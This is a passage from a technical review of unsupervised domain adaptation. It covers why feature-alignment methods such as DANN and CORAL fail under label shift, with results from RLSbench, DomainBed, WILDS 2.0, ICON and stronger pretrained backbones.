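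A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), called such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. This is too strong as practical advice. If prevalence is 50% at one hospital and 48% at the other, exact alignment means the two hospitals' error rates must sum to at least 0.02, but removing a difference in staining could easily reduce that sum by more than 0.02.

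The predicted failure occurs when class frequencies differ a lot between source and target. Wu's team built a two-class problem with one cluster of points per class, a balanced source, and a target split 10% to 90%. By the argument above, a model with matched features and no source errors can reach at most 60% target accuracy. DANN averaged 59.1%, while source-only training reached 89.4%. When the target was balanced and nothing else changed, DANN exceeded 99%, so the difference in class frequencies caused the failure.

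Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on pairs drawn from three datasets of digit images whose class frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. They attributed the decline to the difference in class frequencies. The results fit that explanation, but the datasets also differ in appearance, so this is weaker evidence than the two-cluster test.

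### Crossed classes

Equal class frequencies don't guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues showed this with an example in which each input is a single number:

- Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive.
- Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive.

In one example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both domains perfectly. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match exactly. But the source positives now lie above 0.5 and the target positives below it. For instance, the positive source input −0.2 and the negative target input 1.8 both become 0.8. The rule "positive above 0.5" therefore makes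 no source errors but gets every target label wrong. The lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule can achieve rises from 0 before the transformation to 1 after it.

If the extractor instead maps each target input $x$ to $2-x$, the features still match, and the target positives line up with the source positives. Both mappings have zero source error and zero divergence, so the alignment objective does not favour the correct one. Wu and colleagues thought this problem affected every domain-adversarial method published until then, and they left open how to guarantee the right alignment in general.

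It is hard to say how often real networks cross classes. The example requires a gap between the domains, because the extractor has to treat source and target inputs differently. Wu's team showed that crossing is impossible under a fairly natural condition. Suppose the source has small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target has medium-sized and large ones. A continuous extractor can't send the large cats to the dog region while leaving the medium-sized cats where they are if a chain of similar images connects the two groups and a clear margin separates the regions. There may be no such chain between renderings and photographs, or between photographs and quick drawings.

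### Lost information

Alignment discards differences between domains, some of which may matter for the label. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with two input variables, each between −1 and 1. In both domains, the label is positive whenever the second variable is positive. The two variables always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

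An extractor that keeps only one of the two variables can match the features perfectly whichever one it keeps, because each variable on its own has the same distribution in both domains. Either choice also allows perfect source accuracy. Keeping the second variable gives perfect target accuracy too, but if the extractor keeps the first, the classifier learns that negative values mean a positive label and gets every target example wrong.

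In this example, the relation between the full input and the label stayed the same. The relation between the features and the label changed because the extractor had merged inputs with different labels. In a hypothetical hospital version, an extractor gives the same features to one kind of tumour patch and one kind of normal patch. If nine in ten patches with those features are tumour at the source hospital but only one in ten at the target, the right prediction differs between the hospitals, and the features don't indicate which prediction applies.

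An invertible extractor avoids this because it never merges different inputs. But it also can't bring separate domains together, so it doesn't help where alignment is most needed. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggested adding a loss that rewards features from which the network can reconstruct the input.

They also argued that matching whole distributions is often unnecessary. If the source covers the target's support, the region of inputs or features where the target has data, a model can learn the right labels there, and reweighting the source examples corrects for differences in how common they are in each domain. Their bound on target error has one term for target data that fall where source data are scarce and another for lost information. The second term is zero for invertible features, but nobody can measure it without target labels.

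In one experiment, DANN was trained with MNIST as the source while more and more digit classes were removed from the target. With ordinary MNIST digits as the target, DANN got steadily worse, although the source covered everything in the target. With MNIST-M, where the backgrounds also differ, DANN helped at first but eventually did no better than source-only training.

The team then froze DANN's features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels. DANN's features had therefore kept most of the information about the digits, but the source-trained classifier was using it wrongly. This result supports the argument about class frequencies more than the one about lost information.

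### Aligning within classes

Matching tumour patches only with tumour patches, and normal patches only with normal ones, prevents the classes from being mismatched even when prevalence differs between hospitals. However, this requires target labels. Methods use the model's own predictions instead, which assumes that most of them are already right. If the model has already aligned one hospital's tumour patches with the other's normal patches, its predictions contain the same error, and matching by those predictions reinforces it.

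CDAN is the best-known attempt to fix this by conditioning alignment on the model's predictions. Its domain classifier receives every product of a feature and a class probability. For features (2, 1) and probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the products are 1.8 and 0.2 for the first feature, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the second. Because the probabilities sum to 1, adding each feature's products recovers that feature. If the products match across domains, the features must match too, so the errors in the tumour example still sum to at least 0.40. Conditioning on predictions can help training find a better solution, but it doesn't remove this lower bound.

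### Relaxing the match

Wu and colleagues instead weakened the requirement. They asked only that target features be no more than $1+\beta$ times as dense as source features anywhere:

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}\le 1+\beta$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives exact matching. In the tumour example, normal patches make up 90% of the target and 50% of the source, a ratio of 1.8, so a perfect classifier is possible once $\beta$ is at least 0.8. One version of the method compares the target with only the source examples in each batch that the domain classifier scores as most target-like. With $\beta=4$, it keeps the top fifth.

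The method assumes that the developer can choose a large enough $\beta$ without knowing the target frequencies. A very large $\beta$ weakens the guarantee on target error, which multiplies the source error by $1+\beta$. The method also requires the chain of similar examples described above.

The team tested this version on MNIST and USPS, two sets of handwritten digits. The source data always had all ten digits in equal numbers. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

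| Source → target | Digits in target | Source-only | DANN | Relaxed, $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | All | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| USPS → MNIST | All | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |

DANN beat source-only training when the target had all ten digits, but did worse in three of the four tests where the target had only five. With one setting of $\beta$, the relaxed version beat source-only training in every test, but other settings were less reliable. With $\beta=1$, which in theory is just large enough when half the digits are missing, its accuracy fell to 49.1% on USPS digits 5–9, about 10 points below source-only training.

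### Reweighting by estimated class frequency

If the developer knew the target's class frequencies, the simplest correction would be to weight the source examples to match them. If tumour patches make up 50% of the source and 10% of the target, each tumour patch in the source gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each normal patch gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted source then has the same prevalence as the target, so matching their features no longer forces errors.

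The developer can estimate the target class frequencies from the classifier's error rates on held-out source data and its predictions on target data. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal patches in the source data as tumour. If it then labels 18% of target patches as tumour, the tumour prevalence $p$ in the target data satisfies $0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.18$, so $p$ is 0.10.

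This assumes that patches of each class look the same in both domains. If the new hospital's stain doubles the false-alarm rate to 20%, the classifier labels 27% of target patches as tumour and the estimate rises to 0.21, about twice the true value. Better features would improve the estimate, but the method needs the estimate to learn better features. IW-DANN, an importance-weighted version of DANN from the 2020 follow-up, deals with this by re-estimating the weights after every pass through the data.

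### RLSbench

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested how much these problems matter on larger datasets. It used 14 datasets of images, text and tables, with 56 source-target pairs. It kept each source as it was and resampled each target to have new class frequencies, drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones. Smaller values of a parameter $\alpha$ give more severe shifts. For two equally common classes, the share of one class has a standard deviation of about 0.15 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.41 at $\alpha=0.5$, where one class often makes up nearly the whole target. Four values of $\alpha$ plus the original frequencies, with two random draws each, gave 560 shift pairs.

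The team compared 13 adaptation methods with ERM. All methods used the same architecture on a given dataset, and all image models used strong augmentation. The team tuned the learning rate and regularization for ERM and reused them for the other methods, taking those methods' extra settings from the original papers. It used held-out source data to choose stopping points. The main results used no target labels, which makes the comparison stricter than the one in Musgrave and colleagues' main table, though an alignment method might have done better with its own tuning.

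With little or no label shift, the adaptation methods often beat ERM. Under stronger label shift ($\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$), their accuracy dropped, often below ERM's. On text, DANN lost more accuracy than CDAN, which the paper calls CDANN. Self-training methods other than Noisy Student also got worse, so the lower bound for matched features can't fully explain the drops.

The team also tried two corrections that work with almost any method. Before each pass through the data, resampling draws a source sample with balanced classes and a target sample balanced according to the model's current predictions. After training, reweighting multiplies each class probability by that class's estimated frequency in the target, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model trained on balanced classes gives a patch a 0.6 probability of tumour and the estimated prevalence is 10%, the corrected probability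 is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14.

The table shows the average percent accuracy across all severities, so it doesn't show the drop under severe shift. ERM used only the reweighting, because most of the sources were already balanced.

| Data | ERM | DANN | CDAN | ERM, reweighted | DANN, both corrections | CDAN, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 11 image datasets | 68.9 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
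| VisDA | 53.4 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 52.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 77.0 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| DomainNet, four styles | 50.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| FMoW | 69.0 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| Toxic comments (text) | 86.8 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Income (tabular) | 77.4 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 80.4 |
| Hospital readmission (tabular) | 57.6 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 59.9 |

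Before correction, DANN and CDAN each beat ERM on six of the 11 image datasets. DANN's average lead was 2.0 points, but it falls to about 0.6 when VisDA is excluded. The VisDA gain also depends on the baseline, because ERM scored 58.5% there without augmentation, 5 points more than with it.

Garg and colleagues report that the corrections often recovered 2 to 10 points under severe label shift and had little effect without it. Averaged over all severities, they added 0.9 points to both DANN and CDAN on images. On text and tabular data, reweighting helped ERM about as much as it helped the alignment methods, so a developer with such data could get most of the benefit by reweighting a model trained with ERM.

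On images, reweighting barely improved ERM, and it lowered accuracy on VisDA and DomainNet. The class frequency estimates are less reliable when the classes look very different in the two domains. Classifiers trained with adaptation methods generally gave better estimates on images, so alignment and reweighting can complement each other.

The clearest failure is on FMoW, where DANN was already 9 points below ERM and the corrections lowered it by almost 6 more. The drop came from resampling, since reweighting alone raised DANN from 60.1% to 61.6%. Resampling uses predicted classes to balance the target data, but with 62 classes and about 40% of predictions wrong, the result was probably far from balanced.

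IW-DANN and IW-CDAN were designed for this problem but averaged 70.8% and 71.5% on images, almost the same as the unweighted versions. Garg's team pointed to earlier findings that example weights have little effect on large networks after long training, whereas resampling can still make a difference. FixMatch, a self-training method that trains on confident pseudo-labels under strong augmentation and has no alignment penalty, had the best average on images. It reached 73.4% without any correction, more than either DANN or CDAN achieved with both corrections.

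## Results on WILDS against a tuned baseline

Unlike RLSbench, two other large comparisons tuned every method separately on each dataset. DomainBed, the test suite from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, covers alignment between source domains, without target data. In their WILDS experiments, Sagawa and colleagues gave the alignment methods unlabelled target data wherever it existed.

### Alignment without target data

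Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed from seven image datasets and nine training algorithms. For each dataset, they held out one domain for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this for every domain. They tried each algorithm with 20 random settings per held-out domain. They ran the entire study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that the error bars would reflect chance in both the search and the training. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

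The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out domain, averaged over domains, when validation images from the source domains decide which settings to use.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 77.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| PACS (art, cartoons, photographs, sketches) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 47.2 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
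| DomainNet | 41.2 | 41.8 | 38.4 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.5 |
| Average | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 |

CORAL scored 0.2 points above ERM, and DANN scored 0.6 points below it. The clearest difference was on DomainNet, where DANN scored 2.8 points below ERM and the standard errors were 0.2 or less.

Better selection of settings would have changed the comparison between methods little. When the experimenters chose settings using labels from the test domain, checking accuracy there once per setting, ERM averaged 68.9%, CORAL 69.1% and DANN 68.2%. Using these labels raised ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita from 47.2% to 52.7%, a larger difference than any gap between the three methods in the table.

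ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where the paper makes that comparison. On Office-Home, for example, it reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. The paper attributes these results to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and adds that some competing methods might improve on ERM given the same advantages.

DomainBed also included a version of DANN that uses the true labels, available in every training domain, to align the domains class by class. It averaged 66.1%, slightly less than plain DANN, so mismatched classes can't be the only reason alignment added so little here. Another likely reason is that features common to three source domains need not be the ones that matter in a fourth.

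The paper questions whether its own datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons. It suggests medical images from different hospitals as a better test, and WILDS, released a few months later, includes such a dataset.

Koh and colleagues wanted shifts that lower ERM's performance, so they left out several realistic ones that caused no appreciable drop, including driving scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews by new users. WILDS therefore consists of shifts that ERM handles poorly, which should leave other methods plenty of room to improve. On iWildCam, ERM's macro F1 was 47.0 on cameras seen in training and 31.0 on new ones, according to Koh and colleagues' slides. On FMoW, its accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

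Like DomainBed, the first WILDS experiments used CORAL to align the source domains with each other. Koh's team concluded that existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the performance gap between familiar and new domains. CORAL may have helped a little on iWildCam. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a third-party list of published scores, lists CORAL at 32.8, 1.8 points above the ERM score on the slides.

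### Adding unlabelled target data

The WILDS 2.0 experiments tested whether these penalties work better with the unlabelled data that UDA assumes. Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random configurations of each method on each dataset and gave methods that use unlabelled data about twice as much compute as ERM. They ran more than 600 experiments, which took 7,000 GPU-hours, and repeated each final result with three to ten random seeds.

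For simplicity, they treated all labelled data as one source and all unlabelled data as one target, so the penalties did not account for differences between, for example, the three source hospitals. They did not run either alignment method on wheat detection, where the methods don't apply directly, or on toxic comments, where the labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution.

The procedure for choosing settings put alignment at some disadvantage. On Camelyon17, the penalties aligned the source hospitals with the target hospital, but settings were chosen by their accuracy at a separate validation hospital. A developer without labels from the new hospital would have to choose settings in a similar way.

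The experiments included two successful methods that have no alignment penalty:

- Noisy Student is a self-training method. It trains a teacher on the labelled data until it converges, uses it to pseudo-label the unlabelled data, and trains a student on both sets under strong augmentation. The student can then become the next teacher.
- SwAV is a form of contrastive pre-training. It sorts images into clusters and trains the network to put different views of the same image in the same cluster. The team pre-trained networks this way on the unlabelled images, then fine-tuned them on the source labels.

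The table gives scores on the target domains, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The last column is for ERM also trained on the "unlabelled" data with its true labels, where such labels exist.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV | ERM, fully labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 68.4 (9.2) | 86.7 (1.7) | 91.4 (2.0) | |
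| FMoW | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) | 34.6 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 36.3 (1.0) | 58.7 (1.4) |
| iWildCam | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) | 32.1 (0.7) | 29.0 (2.0) | 44.0 (2.3) |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) | 0.42 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.05) | |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) | 20.4 (0.8) | 27.5 (0.1) | | |
| Amazon | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | | | 56.4 (0.8) |

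These figures come from the paper's April 2022 revision. CORAL and DANN scored below ERM on all six datasets.

SwAV and Noisy Student, which use unlabelled target data without an alignment penalty, beat ERM on some datasets. On Camelyon17, SwAV gained 9.4 points over ERM from the same target patches that DANN used, and its results varied much less between seeds. Noisy Student gained 4.7 points there and 3.0 on FMoW. But neither method beat ERM on iWildCam or PovertyMap.

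The fully labelled runs show how much improvement was possible. On FMoW, true labels raised the score by 23.9 points, about eight times Noisy Student's gain. On Amazon, they raised it by only 2.2 points, so even a very good adaptation method could have gained little.

On iWildCam, the unlabelled photographs come from cameras other than the target ones. Adding true labels for those photographs raised ERM's score from 32.2 to 44.0, so the photographs contained information that helps at the target cameras. None of the methods could extract it without labels.

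### Which differences are reliable

DANN appears to trail ERM most on Camelyon17, which also has the noisiest scores. If each method had ten runs, the standard error of the difference between ERM and CORAL would be about 3.1 points, so CORAL's deficit of 4.1 points could be chance. DANN's deficit of 13.6 points would be more than three standard errors. If each method had three runs, DANN's deficit would be about two standard errors, which is suggestive but far from certain.

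On this dataset, DANN with augmentation scored lower (68.4%) than ERM without it (70.8%). Augmentation improved ERM by 11.2 points here but by far less on the other image datasets: 1.1 points on FMoW, 1.6 on iWildCam and none on PovertyMap.

On FMoW, both alignment methods are within a point of ERM, as is DANN on iWildCam, so these results are best read as ties. The Amazon result is also close to a tie. The alignment methods trailed ERM by 0.9 points there. The 1,334 target reviewers have 75 labelled reviews each on average, so one more correct prediction raises a typical reviewer's accuracy by about 1.3 points, which is more than the whole gap.

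The drops on OGB-MolPCBA are much larger than the variation between runs. CORAL lost 1.7 points and DANN lost 7.9, and no standard deviation for the three methods exceeds 0.8. CORAL's drop of 4.3 points on iWildCam is also well beyond the variation between runs.

PovertyMap scores vary partly because the benchmark averages over five splits of the countries. ERM's correlation was 0.66 on familiar countries and 0.49 on new ones, a drop of 0.17. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.36 for CORAL, and 0.50 and 0.33 for DANN. Alignment lowered the correlation on both familiar and new countries but left the drop between them almost unchanged, so the main problem seems to be that its penalty interfered with learning the task.

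CORAL had a similar problem on iWildCam, where it scored 40.5 on cameras seen in training, compared with ERM's 47.0. On Camelyon17, it was nearly as accurate as ERM at the source hospitals but less accurate at the new hospital. DANN trailed ERM by 3.7 points at the source hospitals and by 13.6 at the new one. A developer who monitored only source accuracy would have missed most of these losses.

With a penalty weight near zero, CORAL and DANN are almost the same as ERM, so a perfect search over a wide enough range should never do much worse than ERM. But the search tried only ten random configurations, which may not have included such a weight, and choosing the best of ten noisy runs is unreliable. A larger search might have reduced the losses, but turning the penalty off would only have matched ERM's score.

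Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that newer alignment methods such as CDAN and MDD can outperform DANN and CORAL, and they suggest that methods which treat each source domain separately might do better. Many of the backbones started from ImageNet weights or relatives of BERT, a language model from 2018, and both alignment and ERM might behave differently on newer backbones.

### A check on DomainNet

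To check whether faulty code explained why most methods did badly, Sagawa and colleagues ran their implementations on a standard UDA test, with DomainNet photographs as the source and sketches as the target. ERM reached 35.9%, CORAL 33.6%, DANN 39.4% and FixMatch 50.2%.

DANN's 3.5-point gain makes a serious bug in its implementation unlikely. It also supports the suspicion that poor settings contributed to the failures of adversarial methods in the original DomainNet experiments. CORAL scored below ERM here too, so there is less evidence that its implementation is sound.

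However, the team tuned these models with target labels, which it did not do on WILDS. The DomainNet and WILDS experiments therefore differ in both the kind of shift and how the team chose settings, so we can't tell how much of the contrast between DANN's 3.5-point gain on DomainNet and its losses on WILDS comes from the shift.

The contrast was more striking for FixMatch, which beat ERM by 14.3 points on sketches but trailed it by 11.0 points on Camelyon17, where it scored 71.0%. The team's tentative explanation is that FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels with every batch from the start of training, when many are wrong. Noisy Student generates pseudo-labels only once its teacher is fully trained, and it improved on ERM in the same test.

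### Which failures label shift could explain

If two domains have different class frequencies, a classifier that uses perfectly matched features must make errors in at least one of them. Whether this explains the WILDS results depends on the class frequencies in the data that the methods aligned, which can differ from those in the test set.

**Camelyon17.** Tumour and normal patches are equally common in the labelled data, including the test set, but not in the unlabelled data. Sagawa and colleagues sampled the unlabelled patches at random from whole slides, where about 95% of patches are normal, and they expect a similar proportion in their sample. CORAL and DANN were therefore trained to match source data with 50% tumour patches to target data with about 5%.

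If DANN matches the features exactly and makes no source errors, it labels half of the unlabelled target patches as tumour, although only 5% are. At least 45% of the patches are therefore normal patches mislabelled as tumour, which is at least 47% of all the normal ones (0.45/0.95). If normal patches in the test set look the same, the model also mislabels at least 47% of those. Half of the test set is normal, so test accuracy can be at most about 76%.

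DANN's actual source error was 13.1%, which loosens the limit. With that error, the model could label as few as 36.9% of the patches as tumour, and the same calculation gives a maximum test accuracy of about 83%. ERM reached 82.0%, so under this limit DANN could beat it by only about one percentage point. Training DANN to match features while keeping source error low also moves it towards the stricter limit.

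In RLSbench, Garg and colleagues needed labels to resample the target, so their Camelyon17 patches must have come from the balanced labelled set. Their resampled label frequencies were centred on equal proportions. DANN scored 9.7 points above ERM in those tests, but 13.6 points below it on WILDS 2.0, where the patches were skewed. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two studies also differ in tuning and other details, but label shift is a good explanation for much of the reversal.

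The skew is also realistic, because most tissue on a new hospital's slides will be normal. Developers who balance their labelled patches before training create the label shift themselves. One untested remedy is to align unlabelled source patches with unlabelled target patches, since both come from whole slides and should have similar proportions of tumour. WILDS 2.0 includes 1.8 million unlabelled patches from the source hospitals, but its experiments used only one type of unlabelled data per dataset.

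**iWildCam.** DANN tied with ERM, while CORAL lost 4.3 points. Label shift seems unlikely to be the main cause of that loss, even though species frequencies differ greatly between cameras. The experiments pooled 243 source cameras and 3,215 unlabelled ones, which should average out much of the difference between individual cameras, and Sagawa's team describes the distributions of the two groups as very similar. Label shift would probably also hurt DANN at least as much as CORAL, because DANN tries to match the whole feature distribution and CORAL matches only means and covariances.

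**PovertyMap.** The wealth index is a number, but the same reasoning applies. If the features match, the model's predictions have the same distribution in the source and target countries, even if one group is poorer. But the score is a correlation, and adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change a correlation, so a difference in average wealth between the two groups would not lower the score by itself. Such a difference also wouldn't easily explain why alignment hurt about as much on familiar countries as on new ones.

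Label shift is plausible in OGB-MolPCBA but can't be measured, because the unlabelled molecules have no assay results. Chemists choose which molecules to test, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that this may have made the labelled molecules different from the unlabelled ones. If chemists tend to test molecules they expect to be active, active molecules would be rarer in the unlabelled set.

The OGB-MolPCBA target is also odd to align with, because its 43,793 labelled molecules come from 43,793 scaffold groups, which makes it a collection of thousands of tiny domains. DANN lost the largest share of ERM's score on OGB-MolPCBA and PovertyMap. According to *Make the U in UDA Matter* (Yue, Zhang and Sun, 2023), neither dataset has a suitable pre-trained backbone. An alignment penalty may do more harm when the network has to learn its features from scratch, but two datasets are too few to be sure.

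Feature alignment does only slightly worse than the baseline on FMoW and Amazon. The reviewers in each Amazon split come from the same distribution, so pooling them leaves hardly any difference for alignment to remove. Matching the pooled features also doesn't specifically help the reviewers for whom the model does worst, and the score depends on them. Similarly, FMoW's score depends on the worst region, but the penalty matches all regions together.

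Label shift therefore explains the large failure on Camelyon17 well, and it might explain the one on OGB-MolPCBA. The losses on PovertyMap and CORAL's loss on iWildCam seem to have other causes. Correcting the class frequencies would be worth trying on hospital slides, but it probably wouldn't have changed the overall result.

### Later claims of success

Yue and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, ICON (invariant consistency learning), led the WILDS 2.0 leaderboard. ICON clusters the unlabelled target examples without using source labels, then trains one classifier to agree with both the source labels and the target clusters. It does not match source features to target features.

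It does this by comparing pairs of examples. If $f(x_i)$ and $f(x_j)$ are the class probabilities that the classifier gives two examples, their similarity is the dot product $\hat y = f(x_i)^\top f(x_j)$. The loss for the pair is

$$-\,b\log\hat y-(1-b)\log(1-\hat y)$$

where $b$ is 1 if the two examples share a class (in the source) or a cluster (in the target), and 0 otherwise. For probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the similarity is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The loss is 0.30 if the examples belong together and 1.35 if they don't. Comparing pairs avoids having to decide which cluster corresponds to which class.

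The full objective is the sum of the average pair loss in each domain, a penalty on the variance between those two losses, and, where it helps, a self-training loss. The penalty discourages fitting one domain well and the other poorly. For example, losses of 0.2 and 0.6 have the same sum as two losses of 0.4, but the penalty applies only to the unequal losses.

The table gives target scores as Yue and colleagues report them. Their ERM scores for PovertyMap and GlobalWheat, the wheat detection task, differ slightly from those in the April 2022 revision of the WILDS 2.0 paper, which are 0.49 and 50.5 respectively.

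| Dataset | ERM | Best earlier method using unlabelled data | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) | 93.8 |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 39.9 |
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 34.5 |
| PovertyMap | 0.48 | 0.45 (SwAV) | 0.49 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.0 | 46.8 (Noisy Student) | 52.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | 28.3 |
| Toxic comments | 66.6 | 66.9 (pseudo-labelling) | 68.8 |
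| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 (further language pre-training) | 54.7 |

ICON matched or beat ERM on all eight datasets, which no method in the original experiments had done. Some of the improvement came from the methods it builds on. Its Camelyon17 backbone was already pre-trained with SwAV, so ICON itself added only about 2.4 of the 11.8 points gained over ERM. On FMoW and iWildCam, it used Noisy Student's self-training. Its lead over ERM was at most half a point on OGB-MolPCBA and Amazon, and at most 0.01 in correlation on PovertyMap.

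ICON also needs the target clusters to correspond to classes. On VisDA, where it was built on FixMatch, ICON reached 87.4% when the number of clusters equalled the number of classes, but only 78.6% with twice as many clusters and 76.2% with half as many. FixMatch alone reached 76.6%. Yue and colleagues suggest that ICON did relatively poorly on PovertyMap and OGB-MolPCBA partly because neither has a well-defined number of classes.

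The team also tried other recent UDA methods on WILDS, but they either did worse than ERM or did not apply to the task. This supports the earlier results, although a team testing its own method has less reason to tune competing methods.

Environment label smoothing, another proposal from 2023, changes DANN itself. DANN normally trains its domain classifier to output 1 for source examples and 0 for target examples. Smoothing replaces these values with softer ones, such as 0.9 and 0.1. With these labels, an output of 0.99 for a source example gives a loss of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for an output of 0.9. Penalizing overconfident outputs in this way should make adversarial training more stable.

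Greater stability would help on Camelyon17, where DANN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across seeds. But the smoothed domain loss still trains the feature extractor to make the two feature distributions identical, so smoothing can't remove the errors caused by differences in tumour frequency between the domains.

### The leaderboards

WILDS kept its labelled data and metrics when it added unlabelled data, so old and new scores are directly comparable. The benchmark is less active now. As of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks software repositories, listed its last code update as January 2024. Third parties still publish lists of scores, but these mix different backbones, and some entries come from authors rerunning other people's methods.

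On iWildCam, Wizwand lists CORAL at 32.8 and a rerun of ERM at 33.3. CORAL combined with another method, SDG, scores 34.6. A rerun of FixMatch scores 35.2, which is 4.2 points higher than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, so differences of a few points between papers may have little to do with the method. The highest scores on the list, up to 46, come from models with much larger backbones.

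On Wizwand's leaderboard *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a self-supervised vision transformer leads with 95.4%. ERM with augmentation designed for this shift has 92.1%, about 17 points more than the highest entry that uses CORAL. The leaderboard is incomplete, since ICON's 93.8% is missing from its top entries.

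## What changed when the backbone was replaced

Most of the results so far come from ResNets and other networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2022, developers could download much stronger backbones pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which has 14.1 million images in 22,000 classes. These included Swin and ViT, transformers that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other, and ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet. If the features from these backbones are already similar across domains, alignment may add little.

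### Better features without adaptation

Kim and colleagues first measured how well better backbones perform without any adaptation. They fine-tuned each backbone on DomainNet's labelled photographs and tested it on the other five styles. ConvNeXt-XL averaged 45.3%, Swin-L 45.1% and ViT-L 43.3%. The image encoder of ALBEF, a model pretrained partly on captioned images, had the highest average, at 50.3%. The best ResNet adaptation result they list is 44.8%, from a ResNet-101 that had labels from five styles as well as unlabelled target images. ALBEF's encoder beat it by 5.5 points after fine-tuning on one style, with no target data.

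This comparison is lopsided, because ConvNeXt-XL has 348 million parameters and ResNet-101 has 42 million. The team's other runs indicate that architecture, size and pre-training data all contributed to the improvement, by roughly similar amounts. On the same five styles, the source-only ResNet-101 averaged 32.9%. ConvNeXt-S, which is about the same size and has the same pre-training data, averaged 36.2%, and the larger ConvNeXt-B averaged 38.6%. Pre-training ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-22K raised its average to 42.2%, and moving to ConvNeXt-XL added the last 3.1 points.

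The gains were uneven. On quick drawings, ConvNeXt-XL reached only 11.4% and ALBEF 12.8%. Extra pre-training data helped most on CUB, which uses photographs of 200 bird species as the source and paintings as the target. Pre-training on ImageNet-22K raised ConvNeXt-B from 45.4% to 65.2% on CUB. It added 3.0 points on iWildCam, where the cameras change but every image is a photograph.

The team also plotted features of Office-Home photographs and clipart before any fine-tuning. ResNet-50's features for the two styles fell in separate regions, while those from ConvNeXt-XL and Swin-L largely mixed and were also better grouped by class. Two-dimensional plots are rough evidence, but these fit the idea that large-scale pre-training partly aligns the features of different domains.

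Source validation accuracy was also a better guide to target accuracy for the larger networks pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which helps when target labels are unavailable. With the smaller networks on CUB and iWildCam, it was such a poor guide that the team used target labels to choose the learning rate and optimizer.

### Adding alignment to the stronger backbones

Kim and colleagues then ran five adaptation methods on Swin-L and ConvNeXt-XL. The table gives target accuracy in per cent for ConvNeXt-XL. The source domain is photographs for every dataset except iWildCam, where it is images from 243 cameras.

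| Method | Office-Home | CUB | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 83.5 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 45.3 |
| DANN | 86.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 48.8 |
| CDAN | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 51.2 |
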